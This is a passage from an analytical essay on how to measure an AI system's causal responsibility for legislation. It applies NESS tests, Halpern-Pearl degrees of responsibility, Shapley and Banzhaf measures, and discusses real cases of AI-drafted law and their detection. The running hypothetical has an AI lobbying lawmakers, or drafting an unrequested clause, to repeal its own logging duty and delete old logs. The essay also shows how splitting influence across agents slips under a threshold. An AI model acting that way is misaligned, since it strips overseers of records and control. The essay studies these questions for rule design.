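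The plain NESS test sometimes gives strange results when one cause leads to another. For example, a member might intend to vote yes until a clumsy email from the AI makes her suspicious. A colleague hears about the email and reassures her, and she votes yes after all. Under the test, the email was a cause of her yes vote because it caused the reassurance, which caused the vote. Yet the email's only effect was to raise a suspicion that the colleague then had to remove.

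Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed that a cause must also make a difference. Under their definition, a NESS cause counts only if its absence would not have been a NESS cause of the same result. This excludes the email, but it also excludes causes that should count. In one of the paper's examples, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the trainee had not fired, his failure to fire would have led the supervisor to kill the victim. So under the earlier definition, the trainee's shot did not cause the death.

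Under the repaired definition, CNESS, a NESS cause counts if its absence would not have produced the result by the same route or by a shorter one made up only of steps from the original. The trainee's shot is a cause again because it killed the victim directly, while his failure to shoot would have done so by a different route, through the supervisor. The email still doesn't count as a cause, because without it the member would have gone straight to a yes vote, which is a shorter route with no new steps.

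Beckers does not discuss legislatures, but the definition is fairly simple to apply to version A. The route runs from the AI's argument through a member's yes vote to the amendment. Without the argument she would have voted no, and a no vote does nothing to pass an amendment, so the AI's absence would not have produced the result along that route. The AI is therefore a cause, even though the 56 other votes would have passed the amendment, because those votes are not on the route. The same reasoning applies to the single moved vote in the 101–0 result.

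The repair therefore does not narrow the test for surplus votes, because the difference it requires can be in how the amendment passed, even if the amendment would have passed anyway. The repaired test also counts the AI as a cause when the AI convinced a member before the whip could call her, because without the AI her vote would have come through the whip, who is not on the actual route. This result depends on including the whip in the model. If the modeller leaves the whip out and records the member as certain to vote yes, her vote no longer depends on the AI.

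### Do votes cause a result at all?

In *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* (2025), an early workshop draft, the philosopher Selim Berker argues that most writing about voting relies on the wrong relation, because votes constitute a result rather than cause it. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. His death was part of what made her a widow, so no process carried an effect from one to the other. Philosophers call this relation grounding. Similarly, if most people in a room are right-handed, facts about the individual people make up the fact about the majority. Berker thinks yes votes make up a winning majority in the same way.

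On this view, the but-for test is the wrong test for the chamber's decision. If two people are in a room, each one's presence makes it true that someone is there, although this would still be true if either one left. If a committee of five passes a measure by four votes to one, any three of the four yes votes are enough, and each yes voter belongs to three of the four possible trios. Each of them therefore helped to pass the measure. Berker also calculates the share of the smallest winning groups that include a given yes vote. This share would be 51 out of 60, or 85 per cent, in version A, and just over half in the 101–0 vote. Berker warns against treating such a figure as a share of responsibility, because a second person who enters the room doesn't make the first only half responsible for someone being there.

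Under an attribution rule based on this view, the AI would cause members to vote yes, and their votes would then constitute the result. Combining causation and constitution in this way seems harmless, since someone who causes a married man's death also makes his wife a widow, even though his death constitutes her becoming a widow rather than causing it.

Berker's view also helps with part of Halpern's objection. The voting rules determine which sets of votes are sufficient for the chamber's decision, so nobody has to find a causal law. The rules also give a reason to model the party bloc as 56 separate votes, because that is how the chamber counts them. The member's decision is harder to analyze, because the AI's influence on her is causal and the voting rules have nothing to do with what persuaded her.

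Knowing that a member helped to make up the majority also doesn't settle whether the AI should discount the amendment. In the 101–0 vote, the member the AI persuaded helped to make up the majority on Berker's account, but the AI gained nothing by persuading her.

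## Can responsibility for a law be divided into shares?

Under the NESS test, an AI that moved one member in a 101–0 vote is as much a cause of the amendment as an AI whose four votes decided a close one. One way to distinguish them is to measure responsibility with a number instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so that the discount rule can apply less strongly to an AI that barely mattered. Computer scientists and voting theorists have proposed several such measures, but for voters rather than lobbyists. The calculations below extend their work by treating the AI as a single voter who casts the four votes it moved, which leaves 56 other yes votes in version A (60–41) and 48 in version B (52–49).

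### How far was the AI from deciding the vote?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, no other vote has to change, so each supporter's degree is 1.

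In version A, six of the 56 other yes voters would have to switch to no before the AI's four votes decided the result, because that would leave 50, one short of a majority. N is 6 and the AI's degree is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. In version B, the other 48 yes votes are already short of a majority, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. For the single moved vote in the 101–0 result, 50 others would have to switch, so the degree is 1/51.

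The rival agents now bear some responsibility too. Each moved four votes in a 56–45 result, so removing one agent's four votes makes the other's decisive. If the model treats the rival's votes as a block, removing them is one change, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it treats them separately, two members must switch, and the degree is 1/3.

These degrees don't add up to one, as shares would. In version B, each of the other 48 yes voters has a degree of 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch before her vote could decide the outcome. Adding the AI's degree of 1 brings the total to 25. Halpern writes that the degree "does not act like probability at all", even though it always lies between 0 and 1.

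The measure also ignores how many votes a cause moved. In version A, the AI moved four votes but gets the same score, 1/7, as an ordinary yes voter who cast one. She becomes decisive if the AI's block and five other members switch, which is six changes. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight and dividing the weight of the cause by that weight plus the weight of the necessary changes. With one unit per vote, the AI's score in version A becomes 4/(4 + 6), or 2/5. Halpern also mentions a version that halves the degree with every change, which would give 1/64 for six changes. He calls the original definition naive, though he cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, and thinks legal uses may call for a different version. All three formulas rank version B above version A, so the ranking depends much less on the choice of formula than the scores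 do.

### When a vote is only part of a cause

The degree of responsibility depends on a definition of cause, and Halpern has since changed his. Under the definitions he developed earlier with Judea Pearl, one may imagine that other people acted differently to test whether a vote could have mattered. Under the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were when testing a possible cause, but not change them.

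The definitions differ when two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote. Each vote is a cause under the earlier definitions, but under the later one the pair is the cause and each vote is only part of it, because changing either vote alone does not change the result. Under this later definition, the AI in version A is part of a cause made up of its four votes and any six other votes for the amendment. If all ten votes switch, the amendment fails by 50 to 51, but it still passes if the AI or any of the six other voters does not switch. In version B, the AI's votes are a cause by themselves.

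Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a degree of responsibility suited to the new definition. A vote's degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of the variables in a cause that includes the vote and any other variables that must be held fixed. In version A, k is 7 (the AI and the six members), so the AI's degree is still 1/7. But an instruction to discount amendments that the AI "caused" would now miss version A unless the drafter added "or was part of the cause of". Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the new definition.

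The number can also change when some participants control large blocks. Halpern again uses the example of two polluters. The larger one dumped enough waste to do the damage alone, but the smaller one did not. Under the later definition, the smaller polluter is not a cause, whatever other amounts the larger one could have dumped.

The same change affects the AI in version A if a party leader controls all 56 other yes votes and could have released any number of them. The AI's degree is then 1/2 under the earlier definitions and 0 under the later one. Halpern isn't sure of the right answer for the smaller polluter, but notes that it would typically count as a contributing cause in law.

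### The Shapley share

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and someone on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1, though the second voter may reasonably feel that responsibility is more diffuse. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it, might help to tell these cases apart.

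If the yes votes are added up one voter at a time, a voter's share of responsibility is the proportion of possible orders in which that voter completes the majority. Suppose a majority is 51 votes, the AI moved m votes, and r others voted yes. The AI completes the majority when between 51 − m and 50 of the others come before it. Its share is the number of whole numbers from 51 − m to 50 that are no larger than r, divided by r + 1.

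In version A, anywhere from 0 to 56 members may come before the AI, and all 57 possibilities are equally likely. The AI completes the majority in four of them, when 47, 48, 49 or 50 members precede it, so its share is 4/57, or 7 per cent. In version B, at most 48 members can precede the AI, so it completes the majority in only two of 49 possibilities, when 47 or 48 members precede it. Its share is 2/49, or 4 per cent, which is smaller than in version A even though the AI decided the vote in version B.

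This happens because the size of a block matters less as a vote gets closer. If the amendment had needed all 52 yes votes, the AI and each of the 48 members would have been equally indispensable, and each would have had a share of 1/49, even though the AI supplied four votes. Version B is within one vote of that case. Version A had votes to spare, so a block of four could complete the majority from more places in the order than a single vote could.

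The fall also depends on treating the AI as one voter. If the four members count separately, all the yes voters have equal shares, and the four members' combined share rises from 4/60 (6.7 per cent) in version A to 4/52 (7.7 per cent) in version B. Both models describe the same lobbying and the same votes, so it would be hard to justify a rule under which the choice between them decides whether the AI is more responsible in the vote where it made the difference.

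### Relative and absolute measures

Braham and van Hees, who work on the theory of voting and responsibility, used the NESS test to define a measure of degree of causation. According to Felsenthal and Machover, this measure is the relative Banzhaf index. A voter's index is the number of winning groups that would lose without that voter, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. If only the actual yes voters can belong to the groups, the AI's index is about 2.5 per cent in version A and 2.1 per cent in version B, so it falls, as the Shapley share does.

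Felsenthal and Machover object to starting from relative shares at all. They describe seven voters with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, who need 11 votes to pass a bill and all vote yes. There are 33 winning groups, and all of them need the largest voter. If we count the winning groups that need each voter, the seven counts add up to 69, so the largest voter's relative share is 33/69, or 11/23. The largest voter then buys one of the single votes. This raises the number of winning groups to 34, all of which still need it, but the counts now add up to 72, so its share is 34/72, or 17/36. Its share has fallen from 47.8 to 47.2 per cent even though it now casts more votes for the bill.

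They trace the paradox to overlap. Several members of a winning group may each be necessary to its win, so the same group is counted once for each of them. Dividing by the total treats these overlapping counts as if they were separate parts of a fixed whole. A relative share also doesn't show how much power each person had. If three people all vote yes, each has a relative share of one third whether the rule requires two votes or three, but any one of them could have stopped the bill alone only under the three-vote rule.

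They instead divide the number of winning groups that would lose without a given voter by the total number of winning groups. The sociologist James Coleman had proposed this ratio as a measure of the "power to prevent action". Each of the three voters scores 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity. The largest of the seven voters scores 1 both before and after its purchase, because no group wins without it.

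In the running example, let K be the number of groups of other yes voters that win only with the AI, which are those with 47 to 50 members. Let L be the number that win with or without it, which are those with 51 or more. Each group counted in L produces two winning groups, one with the AI and one without, so the measure is K/(K + 2L). In version A, K is about 9.26 billion and L is about 4.2 million, which gives about 0.999. In version B, K is 49 (48 groups of 47 members and one of 48) and L is 0, which gives exactly 1.

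The near-tie is surprising because the AI changed nothing in version A. It comes from giving every possible group equal weight. There are about 7.6 billion ways to choose 47 people out of 56, but only about 4.2 million ways to choose 51 or more. Nearly all the possible majorities are therefore narrow ones that need the AI, although the real majority had nine votes to spare.

| Measure | 60–41, AI moved four | 52–49, AI moved four | 101–0, AI moved one |
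|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/7 (14%) | 1 | 1/51 (2%) |
| Shapley share among yes votes | 4/57 (7%) | 2/49 (4%) | 1/101 (1%) |
| Felsenthal and Machover's absolute measure | 0.999 | 1 | 0.08 |

The measures give different results because they measure different things. Chockler and Halpern's depends only on the hypothetical vote closest to the actual one in which the AI would have been decisive. The Shapley calculation gives each possible number of earlier votes the same weight and divides one unit of credit among all the yes voters. Felsenthal and Machover give each possible group the same weight, so group sizes that can be formed in more ways count for more. They defend this as a benchmark for someone who knows the voting rule and the recorded vote but nothing about how the voters influence one another, and they accept that real applications may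 allow more information.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a true number for these measures to approximate. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that we can talk of larger and smaller contributions even if causation itself does not come in degrees. Other things that clearly come in degrees can explain such talk, though no single quantity could explain all of it. The voting results fit this view fairly well. The number of votes the AI moved, the number of votes to spare and the number of majorities that would need it are all good quantities, but they don't vary together.

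A rule-maker therefore has to choose the quantity that suits the rule's purpose. The degree of responsibility seems to suit a discount rule, which is meant to deny the AI any benefit. It is 1 exactly when the AI is a but-for cause, and it falls as the margin grows. The absolute measure is also 1 exactly when the AI is a but-for cause, but it hardly distinguishes version A from version B. The Shapley share is better suited to dividing a prize among the amendment's supporters.

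### A share is not a probability

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing how the votes were cast and what moved them. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for uncertainty, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility, or the average across all possible situations weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

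The same fraction can therefore describe very different positions. Suppose that an amendment passes by 52 to 49, and the AI thinks there is a one in seven chance that it moved four members and a six in seven chance that it moved nobody. Its degree of blame is 1/7. In version A, the AI's degree of responsibility is also 1/7, but with no uncertainty. That AI knows the amendment would have passed anyway, while the uncertain AI may have caused the whole repeal. If an attribution rule reports only the fraction, nobody can tell these positions apart, even though the uncertain AI has a much stronger reason to keep its logs.

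The probabilities also depend on when one assesses them and what the agent ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern define blame by the agent's beliefs before it acts, but they recognise that its beliefs afterwards may matter too. Halpern suggests using the earlier beliefs for deciding whether to act and the later ones for judging what has happened. A discount rule applies once the amendment is law, so the later beliefs seem right. Halpern illustrates the second point with a doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 on his actual beliefs, but a lawyer would argue that he should have read the literature. Similarly, an AI that never looked up how members voted shouldn't get a lower figure because of its ignorance.

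Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, sometimes bases damages on such a probability. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, where a cold costs $300. If the neighbour falls ill, there is a one in three chance that he would have stayed healthy without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100. The farmer caused either all of the cold or none of it, and the $100 reflects uncertainty about which is true.

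Market-share liability works in a similar way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify which of its many manufacturers had supplied it. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would be liable for a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the doses her mother took. A company with a tenth of the market may not have supplied the drug in a particular case, but if it pays a tenth of the damages in every case, its total payments roughly match the harm its product caused.

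Courts disagree about whether to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld damages for a man whose doctor had negligently failed to diagnose his stomach cancer. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and put his chance of survival before the negligence at 37.5 per cent, so the award was $328,125. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that a patient was not entitled to compensation just because a late diagnosis had reduced his chance of surviving from 42 to 25 per cent.

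These decisions make sense of fractions because money, unlike a logging duty, can be averaged over many patients or many victims.

American tort law does not always divide liability, even when it could. Chockler and Halpern imagine that two children's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the whole $100 from one of them if the other has no money. The degrees might guide how wrongdoers split the payment among themselves, but they don't reduce what the victim can demand.

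### What can a fraction do to a logging duty?

Damages can be divided because they have a total. If two children are liable for a $100 bottle, its owner is entitled to $100 only once, so one child's payment reduces what the other owes. Logs can't be divided this way, because each of the two rival agents records its own actions and one agent's records cannot replace the other's. If both keep complete logs, nobody has been compensated twice, so the usual reason for splitting liability among several causes doesn't apply. The only remaining reason is the thought that an AI with little influence should bear a lighter burden.

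Some duties contain a number that one could reduce. If the old law required logs to be kept for five years, an AI with a 1/7 degree of responsibility might keep them for eight to nine months. But no legislature considered that retention period. Many other duties, such as a duty to obtain approval before an irreversible act, contain nothing comparable to reduce.

The simplest method is to set a threshold that converts the fraction into a yes-or-no verdict. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) describes a threshold in software that checks hardware designs. Engineers look only for the causes with the highest degrees of responsibility, because calculating every degree is impractical for all but very small systems. In a discount rule, the threshold would instead decide who has to obey.

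Suppose an AI must discount an amendment if its degree of responsibility is at least 1/5. In the chamber of 101, this is a but-for test with a safety margin: the AI is exempt only if the amendment would have passed without it with at least four votes to spare. The rule gives sensible results in the main examples. In version A, the amendment would have passed without the AI with five votes to spare, so that AI may stop logging, as may the AI in the 101–0 vote. The AI in version B and both rival agents must keep logging, however the rivals' votes are counted.

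Any threshold is flawed because influence can be divided among enough agents to keep each one below it. If eight agents each move one vote in the 56–45 result, five other members must switch before any one agent's vote is decisive. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6, which is below 1/5, so all eight may stop logging even though the amendment would have failed without them. A threshold of 1/6 would cover these eight, but not a larger number of agents behind a larger majority. With any threshold, a single vote can also determine whether an agent has to log at all, and the formula gives no reason to choose 1/5 over 1/4 or 1/10.

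A threshold on the Shapley share would be worse. A 5 per cent threshold would require logs in version A, where the AI's share is 7 per cent, but not in version B, where it is 4 per cent.

A lottery could instead decide whether the AI keeps the duty, with a probability equal to its degree. In version A, the AI would have a one-in-seven chance of having to log everything, and otherwise it would have to log nothing. The burden would match the degree on average, but anyone who later needed a particular agent's records would find either all of them or none. Two agents with identical conduct could also end up under different rules.

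Drawing separately for each action would spread the risk, and the AI would log about a seventh of its actions. Random checks can discourage misconduct if the agent can't predict which actions they will cover, but here the AI makes the record itself, so it would know which actions were going unlogged unless somebody else made the draw afterwards. Even an honestly drawn sample would probably be useless for reconstructing an incident that took many steps. If the AI had a duty to seek approval before irreversible actions, it would skip about six requests in seven, which comes close to abolishing the duty.

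**Weighted penalties.** A third possibility is to let the AI break the old duty but penalise it according to its degree of responsibility for the amendment. Suppose the full penalty for failing to log is 70 points, subtracted from whatever the AI is trying to maximise. The full penalty applies in version B, but only 10 points apply in version A. If the AI gains 15 points by not logging, it stops logging in version A and keeps logging in version B. A weighted penalty changes gradually with the degree of responsibility, unlike a threshold, and treats identical agents identically, unlike a lottery.

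The penalty also depends on which measure of responsibility is used. Felsenthal and Machover describe several firms that poison a river and split a fixed fine by relative shares. The worst polluter can sometimes pay less after taking over a smaller firm and dumping that firm's waste too. Basing the penalty on the degree of responsibility avoids splitting a fixed total, but it leaves a more basic problem. Any weighted penalty turns the discounted duty from a side constraint into something the AI can trade off against other goals. If not logging were worth 80 points, the AI would stop logging even in version B, where its own four votes had repealed the duty.

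## Does writing a bill count as causing it?

In the examples so far, the AI persuaded members to support an amendment. An AI can also write the amendment without persuading anyone. Drafting differs from writing letters to lawmakers, which may change their minds but doesn't add text to a statute. Drafting can bring a bill into existence, determine its wording, and influence whether it passes. An AI may cause one of these effects without the others, so the but-for and NESS tests have to be applied to each separately.

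### The Porto Alegre water meters

The best-documented case is a 2023 ordinance in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. According to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*, residents had asked a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, for a law to stop the city from charging them for stolen water meters. He gave ChatGPT a one-sentence request for such a bill. The city council, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, later published his request, ChatGPT's text and the council's revisions.

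ChatGPT produced eight articles and a written justification. The first two articles prohibited the charge and made the water department pay for the new meter, as Rosário had asked. The others went further, requiring owners to report a theft immediately and the department to replace the meter within 30 days. If the department missed the deadline, the owner would not pay water bills for the period without a meter. The department could still charge an owner whose negligence had led to the theft, and it could issue further rules.

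Rosário's office filed the text unaltered on 7 June 2023. The council's drafting section then turned it into an addition to a 1987 law, changing the wording of every article, extending the protection from owners to users of the service, and deleting the power to issue further rules. The enacted text, in Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), follows this revision but keeps ChatGPT's other proposals. All 36 members approved it, and Rosário revealed its origin only after the mayor had signed it. He called it the first Brazilian law made exclusively by AI, which is roughly true of the content but not of the wording.

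### What would a human have written?

ChatGPT was probably not a but-for cause of the bill's existence. Residents wanted the bill and Rosário was willing to sponsor it, so it would probably have existed anyway. He said that the chatbot did in about 15 seconds what would otherwise have taken three days, according to BOOM's *AI Steps Into Legislation*. Without ChatGPT, the bill would more likely have come later than not at all, though a busy councillor might never have found three days to work on water meters. ChatGPT was a cause under the NESS test, because the request, its text and the decision to file that text were together enough to put a bill before the council, and the other two would not have been enough without the text.

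Applying the but-for test to the wording means guessing what a human draft would have contained. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) quotes Rosário as saying that councillors commonly copy a similar law from another city. Any such draft would have prohibited the charge, since that was the purpose of the bill, and it would probably have told people to report thefts. ChatGPT more likely caused the waiver of water bills, which Rosário said he thought was a good idea and kept "even though it wasn't mine". The negligence exception is harder to judge. It works against the residents who asked for the law, so a person drafting for them might have left it out, but a lawyer protecting the city's budget might have added it. The NESS test avoids this guesswork by attributing to ChatGPT every provision that it proposed and the council kept, including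 the prohibition that Rosário had requested.

Small choices of wording can matter as much as whole clauses. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives the example of a bill that defines "state" too narrowly, so that people in tribal nations or Washington DC may miss out on the benefits it creates. Lawyers in the House's Office of Legislative Counsel would otherwise have written much of the text that AI now drafts. One person who has advised the office said that it spends more time fixing AI drafts than it would need to write them from scratch. If the lawyers replace the AI's definition with the one they would have used anyway, the AI has no but-for effect on that part of the law.

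In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran a commercial AI detector over all the bills proposed in the last two Congresses and used the chatbot Claude to rate their ideology. He found no sign that AI had changed the policy content of substantive bills. The blog post is preliminary, and he has already withdrawn a separate result about staff who changed offices. An average rating of ideology would also miss a change to a single clause, such as one that shortened how long an AI must keep its logs.

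### Drafting and passage

Porto Alegre's council would presumably have passed the same ordinance if a person had written it, so ChatGPT was not a but-for cause of its passage. The bill's justification might have changed some votes. ChatGPT wrote it, the drafting section left it unchanged, and it appeared in the bill above the councillor's name (Rosário, 2023, *Projeto de Lei Complementar*). But the vote was 36–0, so the justification would have had to change the minds of half the council to alter the result, and nothing suggests that it did.

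Rosário told the Associated Press that the bill would not even have come to a vote if he had revealed its origin. On his account, keeping quiet about ChatGPT was decisive. That doesn't make ChatGPT's contribution decisive, because a bill written by a person would not have needed the secrecy.

The NESS test gives a much broader answer. Nineteen yes votes are a majority of 36, but they cannot enact anything without a text to vote on. The drafter's work is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set whenever a bill passes, so every drafter counts as a cause of every law it drafted. By the same reasoning, the clerk who registered the bill is also a cause.

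A bill's wording sometimes affects its chances of passing. In January 2026, a group of House conservatives published a budget plan that they had prepared with a "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what can go into budget bills that need only a simple majority to pass. A clause that breaks the rule can in practice need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to stay in the bill. If an AI found compliant wording that human drafters would have missed, it could be a but-for cause of the clause's passage without persuading any senators.

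Keeping the three effects apart gives a sensible result in the running example. Suppose a committee's staff ask an AI to draft the repeal of the logging duty, and it adds an unrequested clause allowing agents to delete their existing logs. The amendment passes by 60 to 41, and the AI has not spoken to any members. The staff would have written the repeal themselves, so under the but-for test the AI may stop keeping new logs. If no human would have added the deletion clause, the AI caused that part of the law and must keep its old logs, assuming the clause can be separated from the rest of the statute. Under NESS, the AI caused both parts and must also keep making new logs.

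### Does the members' vote break the chain?

A draft has no legal force until members vote for it. In tort and criminal law, another person's free and informed decision can break the chain of causation between an earlier act and its result, a principle Hart and Honoré defended. Applying this principle to legislation would make the members, rather than the drafter, the cause of the law.

The British government describes responsibility for its bills similarly. In *Cabinet Office*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Thomas-Symonds (2026) said that officials use AI mostly to check and critique drafts, that a lead human drafter remains responsible for producing each draft, and that Parliament is responsible for scrutinising and amending it. This covers who is responsible for the text but doesn't establish who caused its wording. An official can be responsible for a clause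 that a model wrote, much as an editor is responsible for a reporter's article.

Applied strictly, the argument from the members' vote would leave almost no cases for a discount rule to cover. The four members whom the AI persuaded in version B also made free and informed decisions, so their votes would break the chain too. Courts use the principle to decide who is liable for harm, which is not the purpose of a discount rule. A narrower version seems more useful, in which a vote breaks the chain only for what the members knowingly chose.

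Porto Alegre's councillors probably knew what they were voting for. The ordinance was short, committees had vetted it, and its text included the deadline and exceptions. But they did not know who had written it. The council's president called this a "dangerous precedent". Schneier, in *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, approves of legislators using AI to help draft laws but thinks Rosário should have disclosed it before the vote.

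Still, the rule about water meters did not benefit ChatGPT, and knowing who wrote it would not have changed what it did. But if an AI drafted a clause that loosened its own duties, a member who knew this might read the clause more suspiciously, as she would if a company had written its own tax exemption. Undisclosed drafting therefore most weakens the argument from an informed vote in the cases a discount rule is meant to cover.

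Disclosure would not always be enough. Schneier warns that AI could make it easier to produce what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", meaning loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. Members who know an AI wrote the bill but miss the loophole have not knowingly chosen it. Review by lawyers helps, but some text may escape it. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue reports that Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, said policy staff worry about lobbyists giving committees AI-written amendments that no legislative lawyer has checked, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

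### How much law do AI systems write?

Many people who work in legislatures now use AI, but there is much less evidence of AI-written text becoming law. The Economist (2026) reports a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff said they had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024. The survey counted any use, including summarising documents and answering email.

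In *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026), South Dakota legislators are unusually open about their use of AI. Kent Roe runs all his bill drafts through Grok, xAI's chatbot, to refine them, but has not used it to write one from scratch. John Hughes used Grok, with Roe's help, to fit a new class of taxable property into the state's existing tax system, but a committee rejected the bill. Amber Hulse used AI to look up other states' laws for a colleague, who used the results to amend a bill that also failed. Scott Odenbach has asked Grok for first drafts but couldn't remember for which bills. If a sponsor cannot remember this a few months later, an attribution rule that relies on memory will miss a good deal of AI drafting.

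US House guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. One congresswoman's office filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded", but she said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written, which leaves open the possibility that some were partly AI-written.

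The strongest claim about a national statute comes from Britain. In April, Dunn (2026) reported in the *New Statesman* article *The silent coup* that an act of Parliament already contained text written by a language model. He cited unnamed officials and did not identify the act or quote the text, so readers cannot tell whether it was a phrase or a whole section. The minister's answer in May neither confirmed nor contradicted the report, because a human drafter may take responsibility for a sentence that a model wrote.

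In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to "regularly suggest updates" to the law and issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. Schneier doubts the process would speed up that much, because agreeing on a law usually takes much longer than drafting it. But if an AI suggested an amendment nobody had asked for, the case for calling it a but-for cause of the bill's existence would be stronger than it was for ChatGPT in Porto Alegre.

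Companies also sell drafting tools to American states and agencies. McQue reports that in July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to look for ways to cut regulation by a third. Vulcan's product can also propose statutory text. McQue named the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group as other users, but Vulcan's chief executive denied this in a comment below the article. FiscalNote sells a similar product that helps to draft legislation and forecasts whether bills will pass. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Agencies usually make such rules without a vote of the legislature, so the argument from an informed vote is weaker there and would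 have to rest on the officials who approve the text.

### Detecting AI text in parliaments

Researchers can look for AI-written text even when nobody discloses it. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 older texts from each of the British and Swedish parliaments, nearly all written before 2021. They had language models summarise each text and write a new one from the summary. They then trained a classifier for each language on the human and AI versions. Each classifier gives every word and pair of words a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights in a text, and a high total indicates AI writing. Finally, they applied the classifiers to newer texts.

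The share of British texts with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 3.5 per cent in 2022 to about 15 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The classifier also flagged 2.4 per cent of texts from 2021. Those were false positives, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, and most of the 3.5 per cent for 2022 probably were too. If the error rate stayed at 2.4 per cent, roughly 13 per cent of the 2026 texts would contain AI writing. When the classifier was applied to whole texts, it produced only one false positive for 2021, but it flagged just 2.1 per cent of British texts in 2026. In Sweden's 2025–2026 session, the shares were 9.4 per cent by paragraph and 6.5 per cent for whole texts. The increase looks real in both countries, though its size depends heavily on the method. None of the texts checked for disclosure mentioned any use of AI.

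The paper's description of its data shows that the British texts were written statements from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Ministers mostly use these to announce decisions and report on their work. Edinburgh Napier University (2026) calls them motions in a press release, as the paper does in places. The Swedish texts were motions, in which members propose something that parliament may reject. Neither kind of text is a statute, so the 15 per cent is not an estimate of how much British law AI has written.

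The method would also be harder to apply to statutes. Short passages are harder to classify, and the researchers left out paragraphs of fewer than 30 words, a cutoff that would exclude many clauses. Human drafters may also rewrite the text before it becomes law. In Porto Alegre, a detector applied to the final ordinance would have been analyzing the drafting section's wording, even though most of the provisions came from ChatGPT.

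### What copied bills can show

Lawmakers copied text long before they had chatbots. Interest groups write model bills and offer them to legislators in many states, and researchers can find the copies by comparing wording. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decision-making introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025, partly to trace how far model legislation had spread.

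If two bills share long, unusual passages, they probably have a common source, and their dates may suggest which came first. Comparing text this way might also reveal that legislators in several states used the same AI model, if it gave them all similar clauses. It would be less reliable than tracing a model bill, because a chatbot can word the same idea differently each time and may be repeating an older statute.

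Knowing who wrote a bill's text does not establish that the writer influenced the result. A legislator who has already decided to repeal a logging duty may copy the first suitable text she finds. Without that text, she would copy another or ask the legislature's lawyers to write one, and the same members would vote for it. Even if bills based on a model text pass more often than others, that may be because sponsors choose model texts for proposals that already have support. To show that the text made a difference, researchers would need evidence of what the sponsor wanted beforehand, what alternatives she had, and whether the wording changed members' votes.

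AI can also influence a bill without supplying any of its wording. McQue describes how Priestley used AI tools to see how other states protect the data they hold. The tools led her to a California law, and after contacting a digital rights group, she introduced a bill based on that law. Comparing the texts would link her bill to the California law but wouldn't show that AI had led her to it.

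## Can a change in public opinion be traced to a statute?

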